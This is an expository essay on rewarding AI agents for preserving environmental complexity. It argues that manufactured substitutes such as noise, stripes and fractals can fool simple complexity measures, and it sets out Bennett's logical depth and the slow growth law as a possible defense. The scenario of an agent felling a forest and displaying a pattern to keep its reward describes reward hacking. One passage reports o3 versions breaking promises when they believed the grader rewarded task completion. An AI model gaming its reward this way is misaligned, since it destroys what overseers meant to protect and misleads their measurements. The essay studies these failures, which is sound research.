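# Logical depth and other history-sensitive complexity measures as defenses against cheap substitutes for natural structures

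## Rewards for preserving complexity and the problem of cheap substitutes

A structure-preservation reward is the part of an AI agent's reward that it earns by keeping or raising the measured complexity of its environment. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favor the actions that earn more of it. Destroying a forest, reef or city usually leaves something simpler, so an agent that loses reward when complexity falls has a reason to preserve it. That reason disappears if the agent can easily make a substitute, which is a manufactured pattern that replaces a natural structure while keeping the measured complexity high. The agent can then destroy the structure and still collect the reward.

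Suppose an agent manages a wooded valley and earns reward according to how complex the valley looks from above. It can keep the forest, or it can fell the trees, sell the timber and cover the ground with panels that display a computer-generated pattern as finely detailed as the canopy. If the score depends only on detail in the image, both choices earn the same reward, but clearing the forest also gives the agent the timber and the land.

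Several researchers have proposed measuring an object by its history or the work behind it instead of its surface features. The best-known such measure is Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce the object from a short description. The argument for these measures starts with how simpler ones fail.

### A reward for visual complexity

*How to Pick Strawberries Safely* (Buckley, O'Hare and Collier, 2022) gives a worked example of a reward for preserving structure. The title alludes to Elon Musk's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to grow strawberries, and which levels cities to make room for farmland. Buckley and colleagues blame the way people design rewards. Designers specify what they want, and the reward gives no weight to anything they leave out, such as the wider economy or the surrounding ecology. Buckley and colleagues wanted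 a reward that comes from the environment itself.

They considered two existing candidates, curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity rewards an agent for being surprised by what happens next, which they judged useful only for exploring the unknown. Empowerment rewards an agent for the range of things its actions can bring about, which leaves out every structure those actions don't affect. They argued that an agent rewarded for visual complexity would be "motivated to only further increase the complexity of its environment". They also had a practical motive, since an agent learns slowly from a game that gives only a win or loss at the end, and faster when it gets a score after every move.

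Their measure starts from effective complexity, a proposal to count only the information in an object's regularities and to leave out the irregular remainder. No agreed way of calculating it exists, so they used a neural network as a stand-in. The network, a variational auto-encoder, squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer of 256 numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from those numbers alone. The squeezing half consists of many layers, each with many small filters, and every filter produces a feature map: a grid that records how strongly each part of the image matches that filter's pattern. The raw score adds up the entropy H of all the feature maps, where entropy is low if a map holds nearly the same value everywhere and high if its values are spread out:

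raw score = Σ H(i, j, k)

The sum runs over the tiles i of the image (512 by 512 pixels each), the layers j of the network and the filters k in each layer. The reward rescales this number to lie between 0 and 1:

reward = (raw score − lowest raw score so far) / (highest possible raw score − lowest raw score so far)

For comparison they also tried a much cruder reward, "visual entropy", which simply counts the distinct values in the image.

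The test environment used graphics and unit statistics from the strategy game *Tiberian Sun*. In each battle the agent sees an enemy unit and picks a unit to send against it, and the more cost-effective unit wins. After a victory an image generator advances the agent's territory by one square and fills that square with buildings and units. After a defeat it clears the foremost square to bare ground. Buckley and colleagues compared the two visual rewards with a survival signal, which arrives only at the end of an episode, and with an ideal signal that gives +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. Episodes ran to 10, 20 or 40 battles, with 250 training sessions for each reward signal.

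Agents with the visual-complexity reward learned about as fast as agents with the ideal signal, and their lead over agents with the survival signal grew as episodes got longer. Visual entropy did worse than visual complexity, most clearly at 40 battles. The group worried that strong units in the game might also look more complex, so they replaced the battles with Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and used success there to control the same pictures. Visual complexity again did about as well as the ideal signal. Visual entropy did better than both, and the group suggests this was perhaps because noise in that reward pushed the agent to explore more.

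These results support the claim, which concerns learning speed, that a score computed from pictures can replace a hand-written one where success makes the picture busier. Buckley and colleagues say that few environments outside base-building and city-building games work that way. The experiments did not test preservation. The agent chose a unit for each battle or a push for the cart, and the image generator then placed ready-made graphics in a fixed order. The agent could never replace an existing structure with a substitute. Only open terrain was in the picture before the agent began, and the reward rose as buildings covered it.

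The reward formula may also fail to rule out random noise. Buckley and colleagues argue that their measure will not give noise a high score, because an auto-encoder cannot rebuild it from so few numbers. But this argument depends on checking how well the rebuilt image matches the original, and the formula has no term for that.

### Programs, randomness and generated patterns

Explaining exactly how a measure goes wrong on noise or on a generated pattern requires a few ideas from the theory of computation. A program is a finite string of bits that tells a computer what to do, for example "print 0 a million times". A universal computer can simulate every other computer, given a suitable description of it; an ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, explains that the choice of universal computer hardly matters because a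 program for one will run on another once a fixed translating prefix is added to the front.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer and then stops. In symbols, with U for the computer and |p| for the length of program p:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

*Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990), a handbook chapter, presents this as a formal version of the everyday idea that the information in an object is the essential part of its description. A million zeros have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can print them using only a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which fits in 20 bits. For a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly a "print program", which contains the whole sequence and an instruction to copy it out.

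A string like that is incompressible, meaning it has no description much shorter than itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to show why nearly all strings are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs of n − c bits or fewer, and each program outputs at most one string. So at most one string in 2ᶜ can shrink by c bits or more, which is one in 1,024 for a saving of 10 bits. The ten-digit string 0101010101 has an obvious rule, unlike 1001011100, and the difference in program length becomes large once such strings run to thousands of digits.

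Fractals look far more complicated than their descriptions. They are geometric patterns that show similar detail at many scales. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) notes that they occur in snowflakes and leaves, and that very simple programs can also generate them. The Mandelbrot set, for example, consists of all complex numbers c for which z stays bounded when it starts at 0 and is repeatedly replaced by z² + c. An even simpler method starts at any point and repeatedly jumps halfway towards a randomly chosen corner of a triangle, marking each point where it lands. The marks soon form a triangle made of three half-size copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies, and so on.

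A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by one fixed local rule. Take a row of white cells with a single black one in the middle, and let a cell turn black at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is black now, and white otherwise. With each new row printed under the last, eight rows look like this:

```
.......#.......
......#.#......
.....#...#.....
....#.#.#.#....
...#.......#...
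..#.#.....#.#..
.#...#...#...#.
#.#.#.#.#.#.#.#
```

As more rows are added, they form the same nested triangle as the jumping point. Bennett rejects self-similarity as a sign of complexity, partly because cellular automata can produce it quickly. He adds that some objects people regard as complex, such as the decimal digits of pi, lack it.

### Why noise and fractals score well

An agent rewarded for Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity gains by replacing a forest with television static. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, is the average of log 1/P over the possible outcomes, where P is the probability of each. It is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a greyscale image with 256 shades, the maximum is 8 bits per pixel, and static comes close to it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Static is incompressible,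 so its shortest program is about as long as the image file. An image of a forest has lower Kolmogorov complexity because its repeated textures, shadows and edges allow a shorter program. Bennett concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is best understood as a measure of randomness, because an organised object has to satisfy constraints in order to function, and those constraints leave it with less information than a random string of equal length.

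Exploration researchers know of a similar failure. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses agents rewarded for observations they could not predict. Such an agent benefits from keeping a random display switched on indefinitely, because it collects reward for randomness it already knows about while learning nothing about the world.

Rewarding only middling scores, between those of uniform and random data, would not rule out meaningless substitutes. *Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) gives the example of a string of zeros whose first p per cent is replaced with coin tosses. As p goes from 0 to 100, the entropy rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum, yet the string is meaningless throughout. An agent would only have to tune p to reach the rewarded range. Mahon also points out that nobody has a principled way to choose the limits of that range.

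Measures of visible intricacy do no better. *Minimum Description Length Clustering to Measure Meaningful Image Complexity* (Mahon and Lukasiewicz, 2023) tested seven existing image measures and a new one on photographs and artificial images. All seven existing measures gave white noise higher scores than photographs. The table shows four of them and the new measure, each scaled so that its maximum is 1. Fractal dimension describes how fast the detail of an outline grows at finer scales. The JPEG ratio is compressed file size divided by original file size, and neighbour entropy is the entropy of pairs of shades at set distances from each other.

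| Measure | Photographs (ImageNet) | Black and white stripes | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of shades | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Neighbour entropy | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| JPEG ratio | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mahon and Lukasiewicz's measure | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

By two of these measures the agent in the valley would not even need a generated pattern. Painted stripes would beat the forest.

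The new measure solves the noise problem. It groups pixels of similar colour, then groups small patches by the pixel groups they contain, and repeats this for larger and larger patches. At each level it uses the number of groups that gives the shortest total description of the data, and it scores only the variety in how the groups are arranged. Mahon and Lukasiewicz prove that splitting white noise into more groups never shortens the description, so all of it falls into one group and the score is zero.

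However, some fractals also score highly. Mahon and Lukasiewicz scored nine computer-generated fractal images with fractal dimensions from 1.1 to 1.9. The totals rose from 33.0 for the smoothest to 47.8 for the roughest, and the two roughest scored above the average of 41.8 for a sample of 300 photographs. Mahon and Lukasiewicz present the rising scores as a success, which is reasonable for a measure of how complex an image looks. But if the measure is used to reward preserving structure, a fractal on a panel can earn a higher reward than the scene it replaced. Nine closely related images are a small sample, but a single high-scoring pattern is enough for a substitute.

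Fractals can also partly replace photographs in training neural networks. Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *FDSML*, trained a small image-recognition network on a million fractals, each generated by a few rules like the halfway jump above, with six numbers per rule. After further training on a standard set of small photographs, the network classified 98.00% of them correctly. The same network first trained on real photographs instead of fractals reached 97.92%. On flower species, however, the fractal-trained network reached only 74.21%, against 93.70% for the photograph-trained one. Still, features learned from fractals plainly carry over to natural images. There is no obvious reason why a reward that measures complexity from a network's feature maps, as Buckley's does, would be low for a fractal. Buckley and colleagues did not test one.

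Kolmogorov complexity has a different weakness. An agent can exploit it with noise, for which K(x) is high, but gains nothing by displaying a fractal, because the program for a fractal is short and K(x) is therefore low. Mahon and Lukasiewicz's measure rules out noise but not fractals. The older intricacy measures can be exploited with noise and, in some cases, with simple stripes.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a general reason to expect any short formula of this kind to fail. In *Complexity of value* (2016), he applies the counting argument about incompressible strings to goals. If what people care about consists of many independent facts, a brief rule is unlikely to capture it. One of his cautionary cases is Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to the compression of sensory information, which closely resembles a complexity reward. The argument doesn't show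 where a given measure will fail.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that capable agents will find such gaps. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes brings about catastrophe, even though designers can patch any single failure once they notice it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training increasingly favored whatever they believed their grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

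### Three tests for a measure

The lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010) ask that a good measure be low for simple order, low for plain randomness, and high for things with many strong interactions and varied parts. A structure-preservation reward needs something stricter, because the agent has an incentive to search for exceptions. Three questions apply to every candidate:

1. Does it score the substitute low? Noise and stripes are the easy cases. Harder ones are a fast fractal, a cellular automaton after a very long run, the output of a program that someone made slow on purpose, and a copy of something natural.
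2. Does it score the original high? A measure that gave every object a low score would stop all substitutes and protect no forest. The forest has to score well for its structure, since static can always match it in random detail.
3. Can anyone compute it? The agent needs an actual number at each step of training. Pixel entropy takes a fraction of a second, whereas no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and a practical estimate may have weaknesses that the ideal measure lacks.

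## Logical depth: complexity as the time an object takes to compute

Kolmogorov complexity gives television static a high score because it measures only the length of the shortest program. Logical depth measures how long a shortest, or nearly shortest, program takes to run. Static scores low because its program copies out stored bits and finishes quickly. A blank wall also scores low, because a short loop can print it quickly. An object scores high only if it has a short program that takes a long time to produce it and no program of similar length is faster.

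In 1965 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov pointed out that some objects have very short programs, but that only unrealistically long computations can recover them from short programs (quoted in Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, 2023). He planned to return to the subject but published no more papers on it. Bennett, a physicist at IBM, took up the idea in the 1970s as a way to measure organisation. Gregory Chaitin first described Bennett's measure in print in 1977, and Bennett published his own full account in 1988.

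### Running time as the length of a history

Bennett treats the programs that output a string x as rival explanations of x. A universal computer can carry out any formal deduction and presumably simulate any physical process, so the programs for x include one corresponding to every way x could have come about. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, uses Occam's razor to choose between them. A program that could be s bits shorter contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions. For example, a program that prints a million decimal digits of pi from a stored list needs about 3.3 million bits and explains none of the digits. A program that calculates them needs perhaps a few thousand bits and assumes almost nothing, so it is a far better explanation of where they came from.

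If the shortest program for x is its most plausible explanation, then that program's running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x. Bennett considered defining the depth of x as this running time but rejected the definition because it is unstable. Suppose a string's shortest program has 5,000 bits and runs for 10²⁰ steps, while a 5,003-bit program produces the same string in 10,000 steps. The definition gives a depth of 10²⁰, but a small change to the string, or a switch to another universal computer, could make the fast program the shorter one, and the depth would fall to 10,000. A three-bit difference is also weak evidence for a long history, because coin tosses would produce the slow program only eight times as often as the fast one.

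Bennett therefore added a second number, the significance, which measures how strong the evidence is. A string x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Written as a formula, with T(p) for the number of steps program p takes and K(p) for the Kolmogorov complexity of the program itself, the depth of x at significance s is

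Dₛ(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }

This is the running time of the fastest program for x that cannot be compressed by s bits or more. In the example above, the 5,003-bit program cannot be compressed by ten bits, so it counts at ten bits of significance, and the depth is 10,000 steps.

Many authors use a slightly simpler rule, which admits any program at most s bits longer than the shortest one. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) builds on this rule. The two rules can disagree when a string has many fast programs. For example, a string might have a slow shortest program of 1,000 bits and 1,024 different fast programs of 1,010 bits each. Random coin tosses are as likely to produce one of the fast programs as the slow one, because 1,024 × 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With a margin of five bits, the simpler rule excludes all the fast programs and classifies the string as deep. Bennett's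 definition includes the fast programs because most are incompressible. Specifying which of the 1,024 is meant takes ten bits. Bennett thought such strings might exist but said nobody had proved it.

### The same idea as a statistical test

The coin-tossing typist also leads to a second definition. The algorithmic probability of x, written P(x), is the chance that a universal computer fed with coin tosses as its program outputs x and stops. Each program p contributes 2⁻|p|, the chance of typing exactly that program. Let Pₜ(x) be the part of P(x) that comes from programs finishing within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

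Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

With b = 20, fewer than one in a million of the typist's successes at producing x would come from fast programs. The chance that x arose in under t steps is then lower than the chance of 20 tails in a row. Depth can't make a slow origin certain, since a print program could have produced x by luck.

The two definitions nearly agree. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) prove in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* that switching from one to the other changes the significance by at most about the number of bits needed to write the significance down, plus a constant. To prove one direction, suppose the fast programs for x together supply less than 2⁻ᴮ of P(x). Multiplying each program's probability by 2ᴮ still leaves their total below P(x). Coding theory allows a code one bit shorter for every doubling of probability, so each fast program has a description about B bits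 shorter than itself. Specifying this code requires specifying B, which accounts for the small loss. Bennett preferred the compressibility version because it appeared to give a stronger form of the slow growth law, described below; his reason is quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016).

Computational depth, a close relative of logical depth, fixes a time limit and measures how many extra bits a program needs to produce the object within it. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) defines it as Kᵗ(x) − K(x), where Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within time t, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program with no time limit.

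### Zeros, coin tosses and pi

A string of a million zeros and a record of a million coin tosses are both shallow. A short program can print the zeros in a loop, which takes little longer than printing alone. The program for the coin tosses is long because it contains the whole sequence, but it runs just as fast. Every program needs at least enough time to write its output, so a shallow string has a depth close to its length rather than zero.

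The second million digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, and no known program that is both small and fast produces them. A program that stores the digits and prints them is fast, but it can be compressed by millions of bits, so it fails the significance condition. A small program can calculate the first two million digits and discard the first million, but this takes longer than printing. Bennett says only that the digits may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a short program that produces them faster. Even if they are deep, they are not very deep, since a modern computer calculates two million digits of pi in seconds.

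More useful objects can also have a short description and take a long time to compute. Sunehag gives the example of a chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with a few remaining pieces is won, drawn or lost. A short program containing the rules of chess and of optimal play can generate every entry, but doing so takes an enormous amount of computation. Antunes and colleagues give the similar example of a book on number theory. Its theorems all follow from a few initial definitions, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but a reader given only the theorems would need a long time to reconstruct the proofs. In both cases the depth is plausible but unproved, because a proof would have to show that no short program works faster.

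### A string that is provably deep

Bennett did find a way to build strings whose depth anyone can prove. The method is a diagonal argument, which constructs an object so that it differs from everything on a list. Here the list contains the strings that fast programs are likely to produce. For a chosen length N, the program does the following:

1. Simulate every possible computation that takes fewer than 2ᴺ steps.
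2. For each N-bit string, add up the algorithmic probability that these computations give it.
3. Print the first string, in dictionary order, whose total is below 2^(−N/2).

Such a string must exist. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) strings can each have a probability of 2^(−N/2) or more, and there are 2ᴺ strings to choose from. With N = 10,000, at most 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings fail the test.

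The string the program prints is deep because the program is so short. The program contains only c bits of fixed instructions and the number N, which takes about log N bits. The string's full algorithmic probability is therefore at least about 2^(−log N − c), while the fast computations contribute less than 2^(−N/2), so the string is 2ᴺ-deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence. If N is 10,000 and the instructions take 1,000 bits, the confidence is nearly 4,000 bits.

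A designer can replace 2ᴺ with another time T if T is easy to specify. According to *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), a string of n bits built to have depth T has a significance of about n − K(T) − O(log n), where O(log n) is a term that grows no faster than a multiple of log n. Setting T to a huge number such as 2^(2ⁿ) reduces the significance only a little, because the number takes few symbols to define, while setting T to a number with n random binary digits removes all of it.

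The construction shows that deep strings exist but offers no practical way to make one. Bennett notes that the memory it needs grows exponentially with N and the time doubly exponentially, which is more than any physical machine could supply. It is less clear what feasible machines can do. Bennett explains in his 2012 essay that nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates more depth than a polynomial in the memory it uses, because it is not known whether P equals PSPACE. If the two are equal, every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory is also solvable in a modest amount of time. Most researchers in the field believe that cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist, and if they do, physical processes can efficiently produce far deeper objects. Any practical use of depth depends on this unproven assumption.

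### The slow growth law

The slow growth law is the main reason to consider depth as a defense against cheap substitutes. Under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast randomized process can do so only with low probability.

The proof for a deterministic process takes a few lines. Let F be the process, let x be a shallow object, and let y be the result of applying F to x. Because x is shallow, it has a fast program p that is compressible by fewer than s bits. Now write a program q that runs p and then applies F. It outputs y, it takes only as long as p and F together, and its length is |p| + |F|. If q were very compressible, p would be too, because p can be read off from q by removing the instructions for F. So q is compressible by fewer than s + |F| + c bits, where c is a small constant, and it counts as a plausible fast history for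 y at that significance. In symbols, apart from small overheads in time:

D₍ₛ₊|F|₊c₎(y) ≤ Dₛ(x) + (running time of F)

The argument extends to random choices if the coin tosses that F uses are treated as an extra part of the program. The tosses are compressible by k bits or more with a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ, so the same inequality holds with k added to the significance, except with that probability. For k = 20, this is roughly one in a million.

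The term |F| limits what the law covers. A process can add little significance if its description is short, but a great deal if its description is a million bits long. A machine that stores a deep picture can display it immediately without violating the law, because the depth was already in the machine.

Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, give a shorter proof for infinite sequences, using probabilities in place of program lengths. They compare an object's full algorithmic probability P(x) with a probability p(x) that a computer can calculate, which represents the contribution of fast processes. A deep object has a high ratio P(x)/p(x). To bound the ratio for the output of F, they define q(y) as the sum of p(x) over all inputs x that F turns into y. They then divide the full probability of each output among its inputs, in proportion to p. The result is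 an assignment of probabilities that a computation can approach from below, and P exceeds every such assignment up to a constant factor. It follows that

P(F(x)) / q(F(x)) ≤ constant × P(x) / p(x)

so applying F can raise the ratio by no more than a constant factor.

Strong depth is a strict standard for infinite sequences. It requires that, for every computable time limit t, the gap Kᵗ − K grow without bound as the initial piece gets longer. Bennett proved that the list of which programs eventually halt is strongly deep, and that computable sequences and random sequences are not. Bienvenu and Porter add that a computer supplied with endless coin tosses has probability zero of producing any strongly deep sequence, however long it runs.

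### What the law rules out and what it allows

Bennett's 2012 essay illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture, since the change lowers its free energy. The slow growth law explains why this practically never happens without a seed bacterium. If someone adds one bacterium, the flask quickly fills with bacteria, which the slow growth law permits because the seed was already deep. Copying a deep object, or padding it with zeros or random digits, leaves its depth about the same, so a flask of bacteria is only slightly deeper than a single bacterium.

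Some other measures of organisation fail this test. One is mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two parts of an object together instead of separately. Parts of an organism share a great deal of it, but Bennett points out that hitting a sheet of glass with a hammer also creates a huge amount in an instant, because the fragments have matching random edges. The broken glass still has low logical depth because its likely history is short.

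Under the law, the agent managing the valley cannot start with noise, blank panels or a simple formula and quickly compute a deep pattern to replace the forest. The law still allows the agent to spend a long time on the computation or to bring in something that is already deep.

Combining two shallow objects can also quickly produce a deep one. Let x be a deep string and r a string of coin tosses of the same length. Let y be the string with 1 wherever x and r differ and 0 wherever they agree. For example, if x begins 1011 and r begins 0110, y begins 1101. Both r and y are typical of coin tosses, so each is shallow. But the pair is deep, because comparing r with y in the same way immediately gives back x. This is consistent with the slow-growth law because the depth was already present in the relation between r and y. A reward that scored each object separately and added the scores would not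 count that depth.

The law allows depth to fall quickly. Bennett notes that a culture of bacteria becomes shallow again when it dies and decays into carbon dioxide and water. A fire could therefore destroy in an afternoon depth that took millions of years to build up, and a reward for depth has to supply the incentive to prevent that.

### How the choice of computer affects depth

Switching to a different universal computer changes program lengths by at most a constant but can change running times by a polynomial. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. A depth of a million steps on one computer could be about a trillion on the other. Large differences in depth remain after such a change, but two objects whose depths differ only tenfold could switch order. According to Sunehag, if switching computers changes the length of the shortest description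 by at most c bits, then the depth at significance margin s lies between the depths at s + c and s − c on the other machine.

Logical depth is also meaningful only for objects that are long enough. Bennett puts the minimum at a few thousand bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one simple universal computer simulate another. Semenov and colleagues recall a 1979 example from the computer scientist Leonard Adleman, the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1, which is easy to describe but took a lot of work to find. The number illustrates the idea well but is too short to be usefully deep, because a program that prints it directly is shorter than one that finds it by factoring.

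When Bennett presented the idea at a conference, Andy Albrecht asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". On such a computer the genome would have a one-letter program and no depth. Bennett replied that a machine with the genome built in could not fairly be called simple. The same concern applies to a structure-preservation reward. If the reference computer contained a large image generator, every picture the generator had memorised would count as shallow, including pictures of real forests.

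### Serial and parallel time

Bennett counts the steps of a serial computer, which performs one operation at a time. Machta, in *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, argues for counting the steps of a parallel computer, in which many processors share one memory and work simultaneously. Adding N numbers takes about N steps in series but about log N in parallel, because pairs of processors can combine their results in rounds. Machta's measure also differs from Bennett's in applying to a typical state of a system rather than to one particular state.

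The argument for parallel time is that bigger things need not have longer histories. Simulating twice as much gas takes twice the serial work, although nothing more interesting has happened in it. Parallel time stays about the same because extra processors handle the extra molecules. It also discounts signal travel time. A spiral galaxy takes hundreds of millions of years to form and a hurricane takes days, yet Machta regards them as about equally complex and attributes most of the difference in formation time to distance.

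Machta roughly compares the Sun with life on Earth. The estimate of serial work is the mass of each multiplied by the time it needs to reach a representative state, and the estimate of parallel depth is that time alone.

| | Mass | Time to a representative state | Serial work (mass × time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 10³⁰ kg | 1 million years | 10³⁶ kg-years |
| Biosphere | 10²⁰ kg | 1 billion years | 10²⁹ kg-years |

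The Sun needs ten million times as much serial work to compute as the biosphere, but the biosphere has a thousand times the depth, measured in parallel time. Machta says that these figures are crude and meant only as an illustration. Still, the choice between the two measures would make a large difference to an agent scored on them. Under serial time, the agent could raise its score by filling more land with independent patterns, because the computing time for each one adds to the total. This would not work under parallel time, since the depth of several independent parts is the depth of the deepest one. The drawback of parallel time is that the agent could also lose any part except the deepest without lowering its score.

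Bennett faced the same choice when he discussed the pull-tab of a beer can he had picked up outside the conference hotel. He argued that the tab is so implausible without biological evolution and a civilisation that brews beer that it contains evidence of both. The physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether the tab was as complex as the civilisation. Bennett answered that the civilisation may be considerably deeper on a serial computer. On a parallel computer, it is deeper only if it contains things that are not plausible by-products of a society with beer cans, because the machine can simulate the by-products without taking extra time.

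The number of processors also needs a limit, and Machta lets it grow only as a power of the system's size. With exponentially many processors, a computer could try every possibility at once, and long and short histories would look alike. Even with the limit, the approach depends on the widely held but unproved belief that some calculations are inherently sequential, so that no realistic number of processors would speed them up much. If that belief were wrong, no physical system would have much parallel depth.

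### What one more bit of significance can do

Bennett considers it an advantage that depth uses two numbers, one for the length of the history and one for the strength of the evidence, with no fixed way to convert one into the other. But a reward has to be a single number, so its designer must choose a significance level in advance.

In simple cases the choice matters only moderately. Sunehag considers a search for the one n-bit string that a given test accepts, where the search procedure may receive the first few bits of the string as a hint. Without a hint, the search can take 2ⁿ tests, or about a trillion for n = 40. Each extra bit of the hint halves that number, so time and information trade off smoothly.

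For other strings, raising the significance by a single bit can lower the depth enormously. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi proved that, for suitably chosen strings of length n, the largest such drop grows faster than any computable function of n. At low significance, only the shortest program counts, and for some strings its running time outgrows every computable function. At a significance of about n bits, the print program counts too, and its running time is modest. Only about n one-bit steps separate these two levels, so at least one step must account for about 1/n of the total drop or more, and that share still grows faster than any computable function. The drop is at most the running time of the slowest halting program about as long as the string. This bound, known as the Busy Beaver function, also grows faster than any computable function.

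Whatever significance level a designer picks, some string looks extraordinarily deep at that level and far less deep one bit higher, so no level is safe for every object. The strings in the proof come from the theory of computation, and the theorem is not evidence that forests or genomes behave this way. Depth cannot be computed in general. If it could, a cautious designer could compute it over a range of significance levels and distrust any score that drops sharply within that range.

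### Objects that are easy to confuse with deep ones

Bennett's 2012 essay distinguishes depth from three related properties, which he calls ambitious, cryptic and wise.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Contains evidence of a long computation | The string from the diagonal construction |
| Ambitious | Starts a long but finite computation when run as a program | The shortest program for that string |
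| Cryptic | Does not readily yield a nearly shortest program for itself | Output of a strong pseudorandom generator with a hidden seed |
| Wise | Is deep, and makes many other deep objects quick to compute | The list of which programs halt |

An ambitious object determines a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out. It may be indistinguishable from coin tosses. A shortest program is incompressible, apart from a few bits, because otherwise a shorter one would exist. The shortest program for a deep picture is therefore shallow. An agent could not earn a reward for depth by storing such a program on a disk and never running it.

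A cryptic object is hard to analyse but may be easy to make. A good pseudorandom generator quickly expands a short seed into millions of bits, so its output is shallow, but recovering the seed from that output could take longer than the age of the universe. If a deep object is also cryptic, an inspector who fails to find its short program will mistake it for noise and underestimate its depth.

An object can store the results of a long computation in a form that others can use, and it may need very little information to do so. *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, gives the example of a list recording which programs halt. The first n entries can be computed from the number of those n programs that halt, by running them all side by side until that many have stopped and then marking the rest as never halting. For a million programs, this number fits in 20 bits,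 though the computation may take an immense amount of time. By contrast, a million coin tosses contain about a million bits of information but are of almost no use for solving other problems. Juedes and colleagues prove that an infinite sequence must be strongly deep if it gives real help with a substantial share of computable problems within some computable time limit.

Compressing a deep object too far destroys its depth. Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly typed program halts, encodes which programs halt in exponentially fewer digits than a list of them would need. Working out the answers from those digits takes so long that they are useless in practice, and omega is shallow and random.

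## How logical depth scores fractals and cellular automata

An agent rewarded for logical depth gains almost nothing by covering a valley with ordinary fractals, because the programs that draw them are short and run quickly. Bennett rejected self-similarity as a sign of complexity partly because a measure that counted such quickly made patterns as complex would break the slow growth law. Patterns made by cellular automata can be harder to judge, because a simple rule can run for a very long time with only the last row shown.

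### Comparing depth with size

Because printing takes time, depth has to be compared with the size of the output. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, judge how deep a string is by its depth relative to its length. In raw depth, a billion zeros are a thousand times as deep as a million zeros, although the process that makes them is no more interesting. An agent rewarded for raw depth could increase its reward by putting up larger blank panels or displaying the same panel at higher resolution.

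Dividing depth by the number of bits removes this incentive but penalizes empty space. Padding a deep object with zeros adds bits but hardly changes its depth, so the ratio falls, and a small deep object in a large empty field would score badly. Fixing the image size in advance is simpler. The forest and its substitute then take the same time to print, and any depth beyond that has to come from computation.

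### A Sierpinski triangle in 63 characters

The row of cells that produced the nested Sierpinski triangle earlier follows Rule 90. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules for a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, and writing the result for each as 1 or 0 gives an eight-digit binary number. For this rule, the number is 01011010, or 90 in decimal.

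Take a picture with 1,024 rows of 2,047 cells, or 2,096,128 cells in all. This Python program prints it, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

```
r=1<<1023
for i in range(1024):print(f"{r:02047b}");r=r<<1^r>>1
```

The binary digits of the number r are the cells of the current row. The last instruction shifts one copy of the row left and another right, then marks the places where exactly one copy is black. The program has 63 characters including its line break, or 504 bits, compared with about 2.1 million bits for the picture. A computer without Python would need a longer program, perhaps a few thousand bits.

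A machine that updates one cell at a time might take five steps per cell: two to read the neighbours and one each to compare them, write the result and move on. The whole picture then takes about 10.5 million steps to compute. Printing it from a stored copy takes at least 2.1 million, so computing the picture takes at most about five times as long as printing it. Doubling the number of rows and columns leaves that factor unchanged.

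### Why a short, fast program settles the matter

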